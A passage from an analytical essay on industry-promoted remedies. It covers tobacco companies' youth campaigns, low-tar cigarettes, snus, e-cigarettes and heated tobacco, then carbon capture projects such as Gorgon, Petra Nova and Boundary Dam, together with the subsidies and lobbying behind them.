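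Another study, *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009), followed young Americans over time to compare the industry's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign with "truth", an independent campaign that began in 2000. Those who remembered the "truth" advertisements were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the industry's advertisements were more likely to intend to smoke soon, though no more likely to start. One of the researchers worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth", and people who remember an advertisement may differ in other ways from people who forget it.

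In 2002, Philip Morris also formed a "cessation exploration team" to help adults quit. The team's consultants held 24 focus groups, whose participants could not see why a cigarette company would want its customers to stop. The company wrote six explanations and tested them on further groups, but the team did not settle on any of them. It had decided only to support smokers who had already made up their minds to quit, not to persuade others. It produced QuitAssist, a low-cost online guide that independent researchers found ineffective. McDaniel and colleagues add that the guide gave the company opportunities to meet public health officials.

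The QuitAssist papers are less clear than the 1991 youth document. They show people inside the company struggling to say what they wanted, which is probably common when a business tries to shrink its own market.

### Low-tar cigarettes

Low-tar cigarettes reached far more smokers than any education programme. From the 1960s, many scientists and health officials accepted that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would do less damage. Companies measured tar with a machine that drew on the cigarette, and they lowered the reading by putting ventilation holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air. But smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or smoked harder. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, write that switching to these cigarettes did not benefit public health, and that the industry called smokers' behaviour "smoker compensation".

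Suppose the holes in a cigarette's filter halve the tar and nicotine in each puff. The testing machine takes the same number of puffs as before and records half the tar. A smoker who wants the usual dose of nicotine takes twice as many puffs and inhales as much tar as before.

This is the harmful kind of pre-emption in the model by Maxwell and his colleagues, where people think the harm has fallen when it hasn't. Smokers who believed the reading had a reason to switch brands instead of quitting. Health authorities had believed it too. The reading was wrong because it measured what a machine inhaled rather than what a smoker did.

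In the early 1980s British American Tobacco (BAT) sold a cigarette called Barclay as ultra-low tar, although its design made official machines under-measure the tar. Competitors noticed and took BAT to court in several countries, according to Peeters and Gilmore.

The US government later sued the major cigarette companies under a racketeering law written with organised crime in mind. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled against them and barred them from calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar". According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, she found that the companies had lied, and were still lying, about the health risks of smoking and their marketing to children. The companies' lawyers could dispute the government's reading of the internal documents and present their own evidence, which addresses the worry that the documents were interpreted one-sidedly.

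Tobacco companies worked on a safer cigarette from at least the 1950s. The work slowed in the 1980s, partly because of technical failures and partly because the threat of lawsuits made lawyers fear that a "safer" brand would amount to admitting that the others were dangerous. R.J. Reynolds introduced Premier, which heated nicotine without burning tobacco, in 1988, but smokers disliked it and the company withdrew it.

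### Snus and the language of harm reduction

Snus is moist tobacco that users hold under the lip, often in a small pouch. Using it is much less harmful than smoking, and BAT's scientists thought as early as 1971 that smokeless tobacco was "probably" safer. BAT did not sell any directly until 2005.

Peeters and Gilmore found four BAT position papers from the 1980s that weighed the case for smokeless tobacco. The papers list falling numbers of smokers, restrictions on smoking in public, high profit margins and a chance to improve the image of tobacco, but do not mention the possible health benefit to smokers. A 1981 briefing reads, "We have no wish to aid or hasten any decline in cigarette smoking." BAT expected a pouch called Skoal Bandits to bring in new customers who were too well informed to start smoking, and looked for a Dutch test market with many students.

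BAT dropped the product in 1985 after reports that it contained high levels of nitrosamines, which can cause cancer. Its American maker, UST, sold it in Britain anyway and paid students to promote it to other students, despite a voluntary agreement on tobacco marketing. In 1992 the European Union banned snus and similar products. Sweden, which joined later, obtained an exemption.

Large cigarette companies started buying snus makers in 2002, after the report *Clearing the Smoke* (2001) gave the idea of safer tobacco new standing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, how to assess tobacco products that might be less harmful. The institute's report proposed that companies should need the regulator's approval before claiming that a product reduced risk, and that they should bear the burden of proof. It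 also proposed letting companies sell new products without prior approval if they made no such claim and certified that the products were no more dangerous than existing ones.

Tan and colleagues traced how Philip Morris tried to influence the report, using about 1,000 industry documents and 80 of the institute's own files. The company's law firm compiled profiles of the committee members, and a company manager suggested additional or alternative members, all of whom had industry ties. The committee did not admit industry scientists, but it did invite the companies to present evidence. The companies were pleased with the report, though Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without the companies' efforts.

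By 2011 cigarette companies owned, or had joint ventures with, all the important snus makers. Peeters and Gilmore think the purchases were defensive, because a company that owns both products need not let snus take sales from its cigarettes. They found direct references to the snus business in only 2 of 42 investor presentations by BAT and 4 of 47 by Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States. Meanwhile, the companies were publicly lobbying, on health grounds, for the EU to end its ban on snus.

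A later plan shows the political purpose more directly. In 2014 Philip Morris International wrote a confidential ten-year strategy for its corporate affairs staff, which Reuters later published. *Heated tobacco products* (Bialous and Glantz, 2018) reproduces its aims. The company wanted to establish harm reduction as legitimate public policy and tobacco companies' right to join the debate about regulation as "part of solution". It also planned to recruit allies, including e-cigarette sellers and campaigners for harm reduction. The plan does not show that the company thought its new products were useless, since a firm that believed in them would also want a say in how governments regulated them.

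### Quitting trials

Independent firms, not the cigarette companies, introduced e-cigarettes in about 2007. The large cigarette companies followed, raising their share of the market from 20 percent in 2014 to 44 percent in 2019. The trials therefore test a remedy that the industry adopted and now promotes.

The best summary of these trials is *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a review updated in August 2026 by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. It covers 80 studies with 29,861 adults who smoked, and counts people as having quit if they stopped smoking for at least six months. The charity Cancer Research UK paid for the review.

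| What smokers used | How many in 100 quit | Evidence comparing it with nicotine e-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine e-cigarettes | 8 to 10 | |
| Nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum | 6 | 11 studies, 4,114 people |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 6 | 7 studies, 1,918 people |
| Counselling only, or nothing | 5 | 11 studies, 7,214 people |

Cochrane is confident that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than nicotine replacement therapy does. It is less sure that they work better than counselling or no treatment, because people in those studies knew which treatment they were getting. Serious unwanted effects were rare in the trials, but there were too few studies to rule out serious harm, and the trials were too short to show much about the effects of decades of use.

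Two to four extra quitters in every 100 means that one more person quits for every 25 to 50 smokers who choose an e-cigarette over a patch. More than 90 in 100 keep smoking with either method, and the number is higher with a patch. The gain for each person is modest, but it matters because smoking kills so many people.

Cochrane's main findings do not cover IQOS, the main product Philip Morris International calls smoke-free, which heats tobacco sticks without burning them. By April 2018 companies were advertising reductions of 90 to 95 percent in harmful components, but Bialous and Glantz point out that no evidence then confirmed an equal reduction in harm. In January 2018 an FDA advisory committee recommended against letting the company claim that IQOS reduced risk. In 2020 the FDA allowed a narrower claim, that smokers who switch completely reduce their exposure to harmful chemicals.

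Who pays for a study also seems to matter. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation* (Hamilton, Ponsford and Hartwell, 2024) cites research on e-cigarette safety studies, which found that the odds of a study finding no harm were 67 times higher when the tobacco industry had paid for it.

### Young people, and smokers who use both

The trials recruited adults who already smoked, so they can't show how many people take up nicotine because the products exist. According to figures collected by Hamilton and colleagues, 7.6 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds in Britain were using e-cigarettes in 2023, as were 15 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. The number who vaped regularly had tripled in two years. There were also 4.7 million adult users, most of them current or former smokers.

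It is harder to establish whether vaping leads young people to smoke. One review found that young people who vaped but did not smoke were about three times as likely as others to start smoking. But teenagers who try one risky thing are more likely to try another, so some of them would have smoked anyway. Another pooled analysis confirmed the association but could not establish whether vaping caused it. For every 1,000 smokers who use e-cigarettes instead of patches, 20 to 40 more quit. That gain would disappear if the same products caused more than 40 teenagers to become smokers, and nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how many do.

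The other worry is that people will use both products. A smoker who vapes at the office and smokes at home may find smoke-free laws easier to live with, and so have less reason to quit. In papers from the 1980s, BAT cited bans on public smoking as an argument for smokeless tobacco, and Swedish snus sales rose 17 percent in the year after Sweden's smoke-free law. Cochrane's quit rates avoid this problem because they count only people who stopped smoking, but sales of the products outside trials don't show how many people have given up cigarettes.

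### Cigarette sales

If smokers are switching, cigarette sales should fall. Philip Morris International announced a "smoke-free" future in 2016, and in 2020 it set what it called an aspirational target of shipping no more than 550 billion cigarettes in 2025. The results that Philip Morris International (2026) published in February show whether it met that target.

| Product | Units shipped in 2025 (billions) | Change from 2024 |
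|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 607.4 | down 1.5% |
| Heated tobacco | 155.1 | up 11.0% |
| Oral products, such as nicotine pouches | 20.7 | up 18.5% |
| E-cigarettes | 3.3 | more than doubled |
| All products | 786.5 | up 1.4% |

Philip Morris International shipped about 57 billion more cigarettes than its target, a miss of about 10 percent. *Analysis of Philip Morris International's 'aspirational' target* fitted three kinds of statistical model to the company's shipments from 2008 to 2023 and found that the target only required the trend before 2020 to continue. The models also correctly predicted a miss of more than 10 percent. Shipments fell by about 30 billion cigarettes a year before the company announced the target and by only 3 to 4 billion a year afterward, according to the University of Bath's *Cigarette shipment data casts doubts on tobacco industry claims of transformation*.

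In 2025 Philip Morris International (PMI) shipped about 9 billion fewer cigarettes than the year before but about 20 billion more smoke-free units, so its total shipments rose. Higher prices raised its revenue from cigarettes by 2.5 percent and its gross profit from them by 5.2 percent, even though it sold fewer. Edwards and Hoek (2026) argue in *PMI's 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk 'smoke-free world' rhetoric* that these results call into question the company's claim to be transforming itself.

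One company's shipments are an imperfect measure of smoking, though. When a smoker switches from a rival's cigarettes to IQOS, the company's shipments of heated units rise but its cigarette shipments don't fall. The company may also gain cigarette customers from its rivals in a country where smoking is falling. Still, the figures show that the company has so far been able to sell large numbers of smoke-free products without selling many fewer cigarettes.

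The figures also vary widely by region. In East Asia, Australia and duty-free shops, cigarette shipments fell 10.5 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while heated tobacco grew 6.2 percent. In the region covering South and South-East Asia, the former Soviet states, the Middle East and Africa, where the company ships 57 percent of its cigarettes, cigarette shipments fell 0.2 percent. Smokers seem to be switching in some rich markets, but there is little sign of it where the company ships most of its cigarettes.

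### The case for harm reduction

Advocates of harm reduction start with the smokers whom other policies have failed. *Tobacco harm reduction* describes some 45 million Americans who still smoked after more than 40 years of public health campaigns, and about 438,000 deaths a year. It says the usual advice leaves smokers who can't or won't give up nicotine with two options, "quit or die". Advocates propose nicotine without smoke as a third. *The scientific foundation for tobacco harm reduction, 2006-2011* records that the British government accepted a version of this argument in 2011, when it proposed helping smokers who could not quit to use safer sources of nicotine. The proposal mostly concerned medicines, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes the product.

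Philip Morris International's chief executive argues that smoking has declined where smoke-free products are common, as in Sweden, Japan and New Zealand, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris calls for 'pragmatic' regulation of tobacco and nicotine products*. The company largely credits snus for Sweden's smoking rate of 5.3 percent, the lowest in Europe. In Japan, heated tobacco rose above half of all nicotine sales in December 2025.

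The company has also spent heavily to support its claim. It paid about $16 billion for Swedish Match, the largest snus maker, and nearly all of its investment and research budget goes into smoke-free products, according to Gunther's *Can Big Tobacco redeem itself?*. Those products brought in 41.5 percent of its revenue in 2025, up from nothing ten years earlier. It would be odd to spend so much on public relations. Memos from the 1980s also don't settle what a different company's managers want now.

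The Swedish evidence is weaker than it looks. Critics cited by Peeters and Gilmore found that only 5 percent of male smokers in Sweden had quit by using snus, and that smoking among Swedish women fell from 29 to 14 percent over 20 years though hardly any of them took up snus. Sweden also had strong tobacco laws. Japan is better evidence for the companies, because cigarette sales fell as heated tobacco arrived, and because there are few quitting trials of heated tobacco. But Japan is only one country, and the sales figures don't show how many people there use both products.

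### When the product works and the campaign weakens other measures

Critics and defenders of the industry often rely on different evidence, with critics pointing to the lobbying and defenders to the trials. Both can be right, because a product can help the people who use it while the political campaign around it does the public more harm than the product prevents.

In a hypothetical country with a million smokers, 200,000 try to quit with e-cigarettes instead of patches. On Cochrane's figures, that produces 4,000 to 8,000 extra quitters. But if the makers use this success to persuade the government to drop a cigarette tax that would have led 2 percent of all smokers, or 20,000 people, to quit, the country ends up with at least 12,000 fewer quitters, even though everything the makers said about e-cigarettes was true. The effect of the lobbying depends on which policy the makers oppose, since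 a campaign that only stopped a ban on e-cigarettes would have left the country with more quitters.

*Behind Closed Doors*, by the anti-tobacco campaigners Drago, Bigaignon and Alday (2026), counts 257 declared meetings between tobacco lobbyists and members of the European Parliament from 2023 to September 2025. Philip Morris International had 121 of them, while an alliance of almost 60 tobacco control groups had 12 meetings. Fifteen of the lobbying organisations promote harm reduction, and eight of those are less than three years old.

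Documents obtained by a French campaign group show that the company asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for help with tobacco rules or taxes in ten countries outside the EU, according to The Examination's *Top EU watchdog to investigate tobacco industry's undisclosed meetings with EU staff* (2026). The Commission acted on the company's behalf on three occasions, over Turkey and Mexico. For most of the other countries, the documents do not show whether it did anything. In August 2026 the EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, opened an inquiry into the industry's undisclosed meetings with EU staff. Her predecessor's office found in 2023 that the Commission's failure to be open about such meetings was maladministration, according to Law Society Gazette's *Probe to examine tobacco lobbying in EU* (2026). The Commission says it strictly follows the World Health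 Organization's tobacco treaty, whose Article 5.3 tells governments to protect health policy from the industry.

The requests differ in kind. Nearly all of the ten countries had banned heated tobacco, and the company can reasonably object when a government bans a product that is probably less harmful than cigarettes but leaves cigarettes widely available. Someone who cared only about smokers' health might also lobby against such a policy.

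Japan is harder to judge. Its leaders planned to raise the tax on heated tobacco to match the tax on cigarettes, and in 2023 the company told EU trade officials that the matter was urgent. If heated tobacco is less harmful, there is a case for taxing it less, because the price difference gives smokers a reason to switch. But a government can keep that difference by raising the cigarette tax as well. A company that wanted smokers to switch would welcome the higher cigarette tax, so its position on that tax would be better evidence of its aims than its support for a lower tax on heated tobacco.

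Turkey, the company's second-largest cigarette market, requires tobacco products to contain 30 percent local tobacco. The company supplied EU officials with questions to raise about this rule at the World Trade Organization, and its complaint had little to do with harm reduction.

In Scotland, the tobacco industry used the health argument against a fairly mild rule. In 2022 the Scottish government proposed to restrict e-cigarette advertising, sponsorship by manufacturers and free samples, and to position the products as aids to quitting. Smokers would still have been able to get them. Hamilton and colleagues read ten responses from tobacco companies and organisations linked to them. The responses praised e-cigarettes as a way to quit, largely ignored their use by young people and non-smokers, and asked for delay. Philip Morris's British company cited a 2018 survey in which 2 to 3 percent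 of 13- and 15-year-olds vaped regularly, although newer figures showed a sharp rise. A trade association whose members include the largest cigarette companies called youth access "negligible".

The British government proposed a lifelong ban on tobacco sales to everyone below a certain age. The industry made legal threats and lobbied politicians to weaken the proposal, according to The Examination's *Big tobacco*. A company moving away from cigarettes would have found the ban easier to support.

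## Carbon capture: plant records, public money and lobbying

The operator of a carbon capture plant can meter how much carbon dioxide goes underground, and a regulator can compare the total with what the operator promised. A cigarette company's shipments, by contrast, are a poor guide to how many smokers have switched. In the model by Maxwell and his colleagues, the public is safer when outsiders can measure the remedy. Oil, gas and coal companies have promoted carbon capture while governments debated carbon taxes, limits on new gas fields and closing dates for coal plants.

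### How the process works

Gabbatiss (2026), in *Does the world need ‘carbon capture and storage’ to reach net-zero?*, describes the usual steps. The operator separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust, generally with a chemical solvent, compresses it into a liquid and moves it by pipeline or vehicle. The operator then injects it through wells into an old oil field or a saline aquifer, which is porous rock filled with salty water. The solvent binds carbon dioxide when cool and releases it when heated. Heating the solvent takes a lot of energy, so a power station with capture either sells less electricity or burns more fuel.

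Carbon capture is cheaper at gas fields. Some natural gas comes out of the ground mixed with carbon dioxide, which producers have to remove before they can sell the gas and usually vent into the air. Since they pay for the separation anyway, only compression, transport and injection cost extra. Gas processing accounts for more than half of the world's operating capture capacity, and oil and gas companies hold about 75 percent of the total, according to Sustainability Magazine (2026).

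Carbon capture began as a way to produce oil. In the early 1970s, American and Canadian companies started pumping carbon dioxide into depleted wells, where it loosens oil that ordinary pumping leaves behind. This is called enhanced oil recovery. Most of the gas stays underground, but customers burn the extra oil. *Gorgon shows CCS aims are built on technical uncertainty* (Morrison, 2025) puts the combined capacity of projects that only store carbon dioxide at 11.6 million tonnes a year. That is less than a fifth of the world total, and most of the rest serves oil fields.

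### What a capture rate counts

People who quote a capture rate often disagree about what it is a percentage of. Petra Nova, a capture unit at a coal plant near Houston, took in only part of the exhaust from one of the plant's boilers. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports the technology, reports in *Six key ways Petra Nova has shown that carbon capture works* (2020) that the unit captured 92.4 percent of the carbon dioxide that passed through it, against a target of 90 percent. But its developers designed it to capture only about 33 percent of what the boiler emitted, according to a Reuters story in UGCenter's *Problems plagued US carbon capture project*.

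For every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide the boiler produces, the operator sends 37 to the capture unit, which removes 90 percent of that, or 33 tonnes. The other 67 go up the chimney. If the unit runs for 85 percent of the year, the average captured over the year falls to 28 tonnes. A separate gas turbine powered Petra Nova's capture unit, and its emissions reduce the benefit further.

Critics also dispute the 92.4 percent itself. *The ill fated Petra Nova CCS project* (2025), by IEEFA, a research group sceptical of fossil fuel investment, uses emissions data the plant reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency to estimate a rate of perhaps 65 to 70 percent, or 55 to 58 percent with the turbine included. It also criticises the owners for never publishing the data behind their figure. Its estimates were made from outside the plant, and meter readings from the capture unit would settle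 the matter.

### The larger emissions from the gas that is sold

Gorgon, a gas project on Barrow Island off Western Australia, has the world's largest carbon capture system built purely for storage. Chevron operates the project, and ExxonMobil and Shell own a quarter each. Chevron removes carbon dioxide from the gas before chilling the gas into a liquid for export.

Suppose a gas field brings up 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and customers emit another 50 million by burning the gas, which are round numbers close to Gorgon's. Without capture, the total is 55 million tonnes. If the operator stores 80 percent of the carbon dioxide from the field, the total falls by 4 million, to 51 million. Even perfect capture would leave 50 million, because the equipment does not capture customers' emissions.

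The figure of 50 million tonnes comes from a Chevron planning document that assumed power stations in Asia and the Pacific would burn all the gas. Morrison, who works for IEEFA, calculates that Gorgon's intended 4 million tonnes would cover 8 percent of that figure, and that the amount it stored in 2024–25 covered 2.7 percent.

Whether such a field raises or lowers world emissions depends on what customers would otherwise have used. Coal emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as gas for the same electricity, so gas that replaces coal can cut emissions far more than the capture system does. If the gas replaces wind or solar power, or adds to energy use, nearly all of the 51 million tonnes are additional emissions. When a company says capture makes its gas field clean, that applies only to the 5 million tonnes. A government that approves a field because it has capture is also approving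 the 50 million tonnes.

### Gorgon's record

Chevron planned to inject 3.3 to 4 million tonnes a year, according to the Western Australian government's *Gorgon carbon dioxide injection project*. Australian law makes it report the actual tonnage. These are the figures in its *Gorgon Gas Development and Jansz Feed Gas Pipeline Five-year Environmental Performance Report* (2025), with the shares worked out from them:

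| Year to June | Removed from the gas (million tonnes) | Injected (million tonnes) | Share injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 68% |
| 2022 | 5.30 | 1.69 | 32% |
| 2023 | 5.10 | 1.72 | 34% |
| 2024 | 5.37 | 1.59 | 30% |
| 2025 | 5.23 | 1.33 | 25% |
| Five years | 24.17 | 8.51 | 35% |

Chevron's overview of the same five years gives more than 10.4 million tonnes injected, which the yearly figures don't support.

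Chevron can't inject as much gas as it promised because of pressure in the rock. The gas has to push aside the water already there, and Chevron cannot yet pump out enough water to make room. It has limited injection to keep the pressure acceptable while it modifies old wells and plans new ones. It found no sign of stored gas leaking to the surface, so the rock seems to hold what has been injected.

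Lower volumes raise the cost per tonne, which Morrison puts at AU$265, nearly four times the AU$70 first expected. In November 2026, *Giant Australian oil and gas project released massive methane cloud* (Bunch, 2026) reported that the project had vented methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, to relieve pressure on the faulty system.

Publicity about Gorgon has been more positive than its record. In July 2021, as the project neared 5 million tonnes injected, Chevron Australia announced the milestone and admitted in the same statement that it had missed its injection requirements. A release that day from the national oil and gas lobby, APPEA's *Gas Industry investment and technology helping reduce emissions* (2021), cited Gorgon as evidence that the industry was "walking the walk". Both statements used an accurate tonnage, but the lobby's release omitted the amount vented,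 so its readers could not tell how the project was doing.

### Boundary Dam and Petra Nova

Boundary Dam, in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, became the first power plant to use carbon capture at commercial scale in 2014, when SaskPower, the province's electricity company, fitted it to one coal unit. The official targets were 90 percent capture and a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but in 2021 the plant captured only 442,126 tonnes, after breakdowns that idled the equipment for weeks at a time, according to S&P Global.

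Carbon capture at SaskPower's Boundary Dam 3 plant has since improved. SaskPower reported more than 900,000 tonnes captured in the twelve months to August 2024, the plant's best year but still short of the original annual target. SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2026) gives totals of 721,239 tonnes for 2025 and 7.33 million since 2014, an average of about 650,000 tonnes a year, or two-thirds of the target. In early 2026 the equipment ran almost without a break and captured 232,809 tonnes in three months, but planned maintenance cut the next quarter's total to 113,054 tonnes.

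Petra Nova came closer to its target. Petra Nova Parish Holdings' *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Demonstration Project* (2020), a report the operator had to submit in return for a federal grant, records 3.54 million tonnes captured from 2017 to 2019, about 17 percent below expectations. Parts of the project were out of action on 367 days, and the capture equipment caused only a little over a quarter of those. IEAGHG's *DOE report on Petra Nova* (2020) explains that the unit could sustain its planned rate of 4,700 tonnes a day in any weather, but that the developers had underestimated how often something in the wider system would fail. The coal unit, gas turbine, pipeline and oil field all had to work at once. By the third year the unit was capturing 95 percent of the planned amount, according to the project manager's slides, published by USEA, an American energy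 association.

Petra Nova did worse financially than technically. Its only continuing income came from oil, which the captured gas helped to extract from a field 80 miles away. When the oil price collapsed in 2020, the owners shut the capture unit, since the coal plant could run without it. The government alone had put in $190 million, but NRG Energy later sold its half for $3.6 million. The remaining owner restarted the unit in September 2023, as Oil & Gas Journal's *JX Nippon restarts Petra Nova carbon capture plant in Texas* (2023) reports.

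Using the captured gas to extract oil also reduced the project's climate benefit. NETL, a US government energy laboratory, attributes more than 4.2 million barrels of oil to Petra Nova. Burning a barrel emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the oil would have emitted about 1.8 million tonnes, half of what the project captured. The loss is smaller if the oil replaced oil from elsewhere, but some of it probably added to world supply.

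### Sleipner and the Norwegian tax

The Sleipner gas field in the North Sea is the strongest evidence that carbon storage can work for decades. Norway's state oil company, now called Equinor, began injecting carbon dioxide beneath the seabed there in 1996 and has stored around 20 million tonnes in total. The project stored somewhat under a million tonnes a year for much of its life, but the annual amount has fallen as the field has run down. Repeated seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map the rock, have shown the gas spreading under a layer of shale without leaking.

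The company injected the gas at Sleipner because that cost less than paying the tax Norway had charged on offshore carbon dioxide emissions since 1991. At Gorgon, venting was free for the first few years. The industry's favoured remedy at Sleipner was a way of complying with a stricter rule that was already in place.

The geology at Sleipner also helped, because the sandstone is so large and porous that pressure hardly rose. At Snøhvit, another Norwegian gas field with the same operator and the same tax, pressure built up within three years of the start in 2008, and the company had to move injection to a different layer. A tax gives a company a reason to solve that problem but doesn't help it predict how the rock will respond. Neither Sleipner nor Gorgon captures the carbon dioxide released when customers burn the gas.

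### How many announced projects get built

These plants opened, but many planned projects did not. Wang, Akimoto and Nemet examined 263 capture projects planned between 1995 and 2018 and found in 2021 that developers had cancelled or suspended 43 percent of them, and 78 percent of the larger ones. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell found in 2024 that nearly 90 percent of the capacity planned in an earlier wave never materialised. In Australia, 2 of 18 announced storage projects were operating in December 2024, according to Geoscience Australia's *Australia's Energy Commodity Resources 2025 Carbon capture and storage* (2025), although many of the others are recent and may yet go ahead.

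Announcing carbon capture plants can help an industry head off regulation because it can cite the announcements immediately, while failures take years to show. A minister who delays a rule because ten plants have been announced may end up with only two or three.

Even so, the industry is growing. The Global CCS Institute, a think tank that promotes the technology, counted 77 operating projects in *Carbon capture stays the course despite global headwinds* (2025), up from 50 a year earlier. Its *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) lists 113 in July 2026, but capacity rose only from 64 million to 68 million tonnes a year. Many of the new projects must be small, or transport and store gas that other projects capture. Another 56 million tonnes a year is under construction. Kazlou and colleagues calculated that the world could reach 370 million tonnes a year by 2030 if plans doubled and the failure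 rate halved. Capacity now running or being built comes to about a third of that.

A plant's capacity is the amount it could capture in a year, which can be well above what it does capture. *US Leads Global Surge As Underground CO2 Storage Reaches 43.6M Tons* (George, 2026) reports that 43.6 million tonnes were stored in 2024. Operating capacity was about 51 million tonnes in mid-2024, so if the two counts cover the same projects, plants ran at around 85 percent of capacity on average. Gorgon, at about a third, would then be an outlier, and the technology would be performing better than critics who generalise from Gorgon suggest.

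The amount stored is still tiny, a little over 0.1 percent of the 37.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that fossil fuels emitted in 2024, or about ten hours' worth. *Wind and Solar Avoid 65x More CO2 than Carbon Capture* (Brezden, 2026) describes an analysis by Climate Analytics, a research institute in Berlin, which found that wind and solar power avoided at least 65 times as much carbon dioxide in 2025 as all capture plants could take in. For a government choosing which power stations to fund, the comparison favours wind and solar. It is less useful for a cement works, which can't eliminate its emissions by switching to wind power.

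### Who pays, and who asked

The main American subsidy is a tax credit known as 45Q, after its section of the tax code. Congress created it in 2008 and raised it in 2018 and 2022. The 2022 version paid $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a company captured from a plant and stored, and $60 for each tonne it used to extract oil. In July 2025, Congress raised the rate for oil recovery at newly opened facilities to $85, the same as for storage, in a law that also cut back tax credits for wind and solar power.

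According to slides by Petra Nova's manager, the project never had the 45Q tax credit. A new plant capturing 1.4 million tonnes a year, the amount Petra Nova was designed to capture, could claim about $119 million annually. If it produced oil at Petra Nova's rate of roughly 1.4 million barrels a year, sales at $50 a barrel would bring in $70 million before costs. With the credit, a plant like this might well have survived the oil price collapse of 2020.

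A credit of this kind pays companies to capture carbon dioxide, whereas Norway's tax charges them for releasing it. Both make capture worthwhile, but under the tax a power company also saves money by burning less coal, while under the credit it earns more by keeping a coal unit running. Taxpayers fund the credit, much as cities paid to collect the drinks companies' throwaway cans.

Oil companies have lobbied for this support, and so have others. The Carbon Capture Coalition, which campaigned for 45Q, includes energy companies, labour unions and environmental groups. This is close to Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", in which some groups back a policy for profit and others on moral grounds, although some of the moral supporters here want capture for cement works. Chevron Australia (2025) advertises AU$60 million of public money for Gorgon in a fact sheet. It also cites the International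 Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, as saying that net zero emissions are "virtually impossible" without carbon capture.

In 2023 Vicki Hollub, chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, told an industry conference that capturing carbon dioxide from the air would give oil companies "a license to continue to operate" for decades. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee began investigating ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Shell and two trade groups in 2021, released batches of their internal papers in 2022, and published a joint report with Democratic staff of the Senate Budget Committee in April 2024. One BP paper similarly described carbon capture as a way to enable the full use of fossil fuels through the energy transition and afterwards.

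These papers are weaker evidence than the tobacco files. The committees had thousands of pages, while tobacco researchers had millions. The companies withheld or blacked out much of what staff had asked for, staff from one party chose what to publish, and no judge has assessed the papers. The companies hardly hid the motive the papers record, and it is compatible with believing in the technology. It would be damning if a company had promoted capture to officials while its engineers thought it could never work at the scale promised, but the BP sentence doesn't show that.

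### The case for the technology

Support for carbon capture also comes from outside the oil industry. Gabbatiss notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, calls capture "critical" for cutting emissions in key sectors. Cement is the clearest case because heating limestone (calcium carbonate) to make lime releases carbon dioxide from the rock itself. This accounts for more than half of cement's emissions and would continue even if the kiln ran entirely on clean electricity.

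Steel is a weaker case for carbon capture. Most steelmakers use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore, which produces carbon dioxide whatever supplies the heat. Hydrogen can do the same job, and some companies are building plants to use it, so capture has to compete with hydrogen on price.

The third use of carbon capture is removing carbon dioxide from the air. A facility can burn wood or crop waste and bury the carbon dioxide that the trees and crops absorbed while growing, and other machines capture the gas directly from the air. The IPCC's 2022 assessment treats some removal as unavoidable for reaching net zero, because some emissions from farming and aviation are expected to remain. These methods need the same kinds of pipelines, wells and storage rock as a coal plant with capture, so supporters can reasonably say that early projects at gas fields build skills that later, better uses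 will need.

But the need for capture at a cement works does not justify a new gas field with capture, and companies often conflate the two. The IEA itself drew the distinction in 2023. It calculated that if oil and gas use developed as existing policies implied, keeping warming to 1.5°C would require capturing 32 billion tonnes a year by 2050, which it called inconceivable. That is about 470 times today's capacity. Even the Global CCS Institute concedes that all the projects now planned, if built, would fall short of the goals for the technology, though it concludes that governments should persist.

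### Does the promise delay emission cuts?

A remedy promised for later can weaken regulation now. McLaren and Markusson argued in 2020 that this has happened repeatedly in climate policy, as computer models and policy targets came to rely on one promised technology after another, including carbon capture. They argued that each promise made it easier to put off cuts in fossil fuel use. The sequence is well documented, but it is harder to show that the promises caused the delays, since governments that dislike carbon taxes have many other reasons to delay.

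Experiments give some support. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that Americans who read about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less of a threat, which made them less supportive of policies to cut emissions. A nudge lowered support for a carbon tax in a similar way, and both findings have the same weakness as evidence about how legislatures act.

NETL's account of Petra Nova's benefits included more domestic oil and a way for existing coal plants to keep producing energy. The Provincial Auditor of Saskatchewan's *Planning the shut down and decommissioning of Boundary Dam* gives expected closing dates of 2021 and 2024 for two old units without capture. The closing date of the unit with capture, which dates from 1970 like one of the others, is unknown because it has the equipment. Capture therefore seems to have prolonged a coal unit's life, but the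 other two units were still on standby in February 2025, and the unit with capture emits far less than it used to. SaskPower says that capture has also saved its customers more than $160 million in carbon taxes since 2019. Without capture, a province that wanted to keep burning coal would have found another way to do so, probably with higher emissions.

### When the favoured remedy becomes a duty

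Western Australia approved Gorgon on condition that Chevron capture its carbon dioxide. According to the state Environmental Protection Authority's *Gorgon Gas Development Revised and Expanded Proposal*, the company had to build a system able to inject all the carbon dioxide it removed from the gas, and to inject at least 80 percent over a five-year rolling average. But the condition had no clearly defined starting date. The gas plant opened in March 2016 and injection began in August 2019, so Chevron sold gas and vented the carbon dioxide for more than three years.

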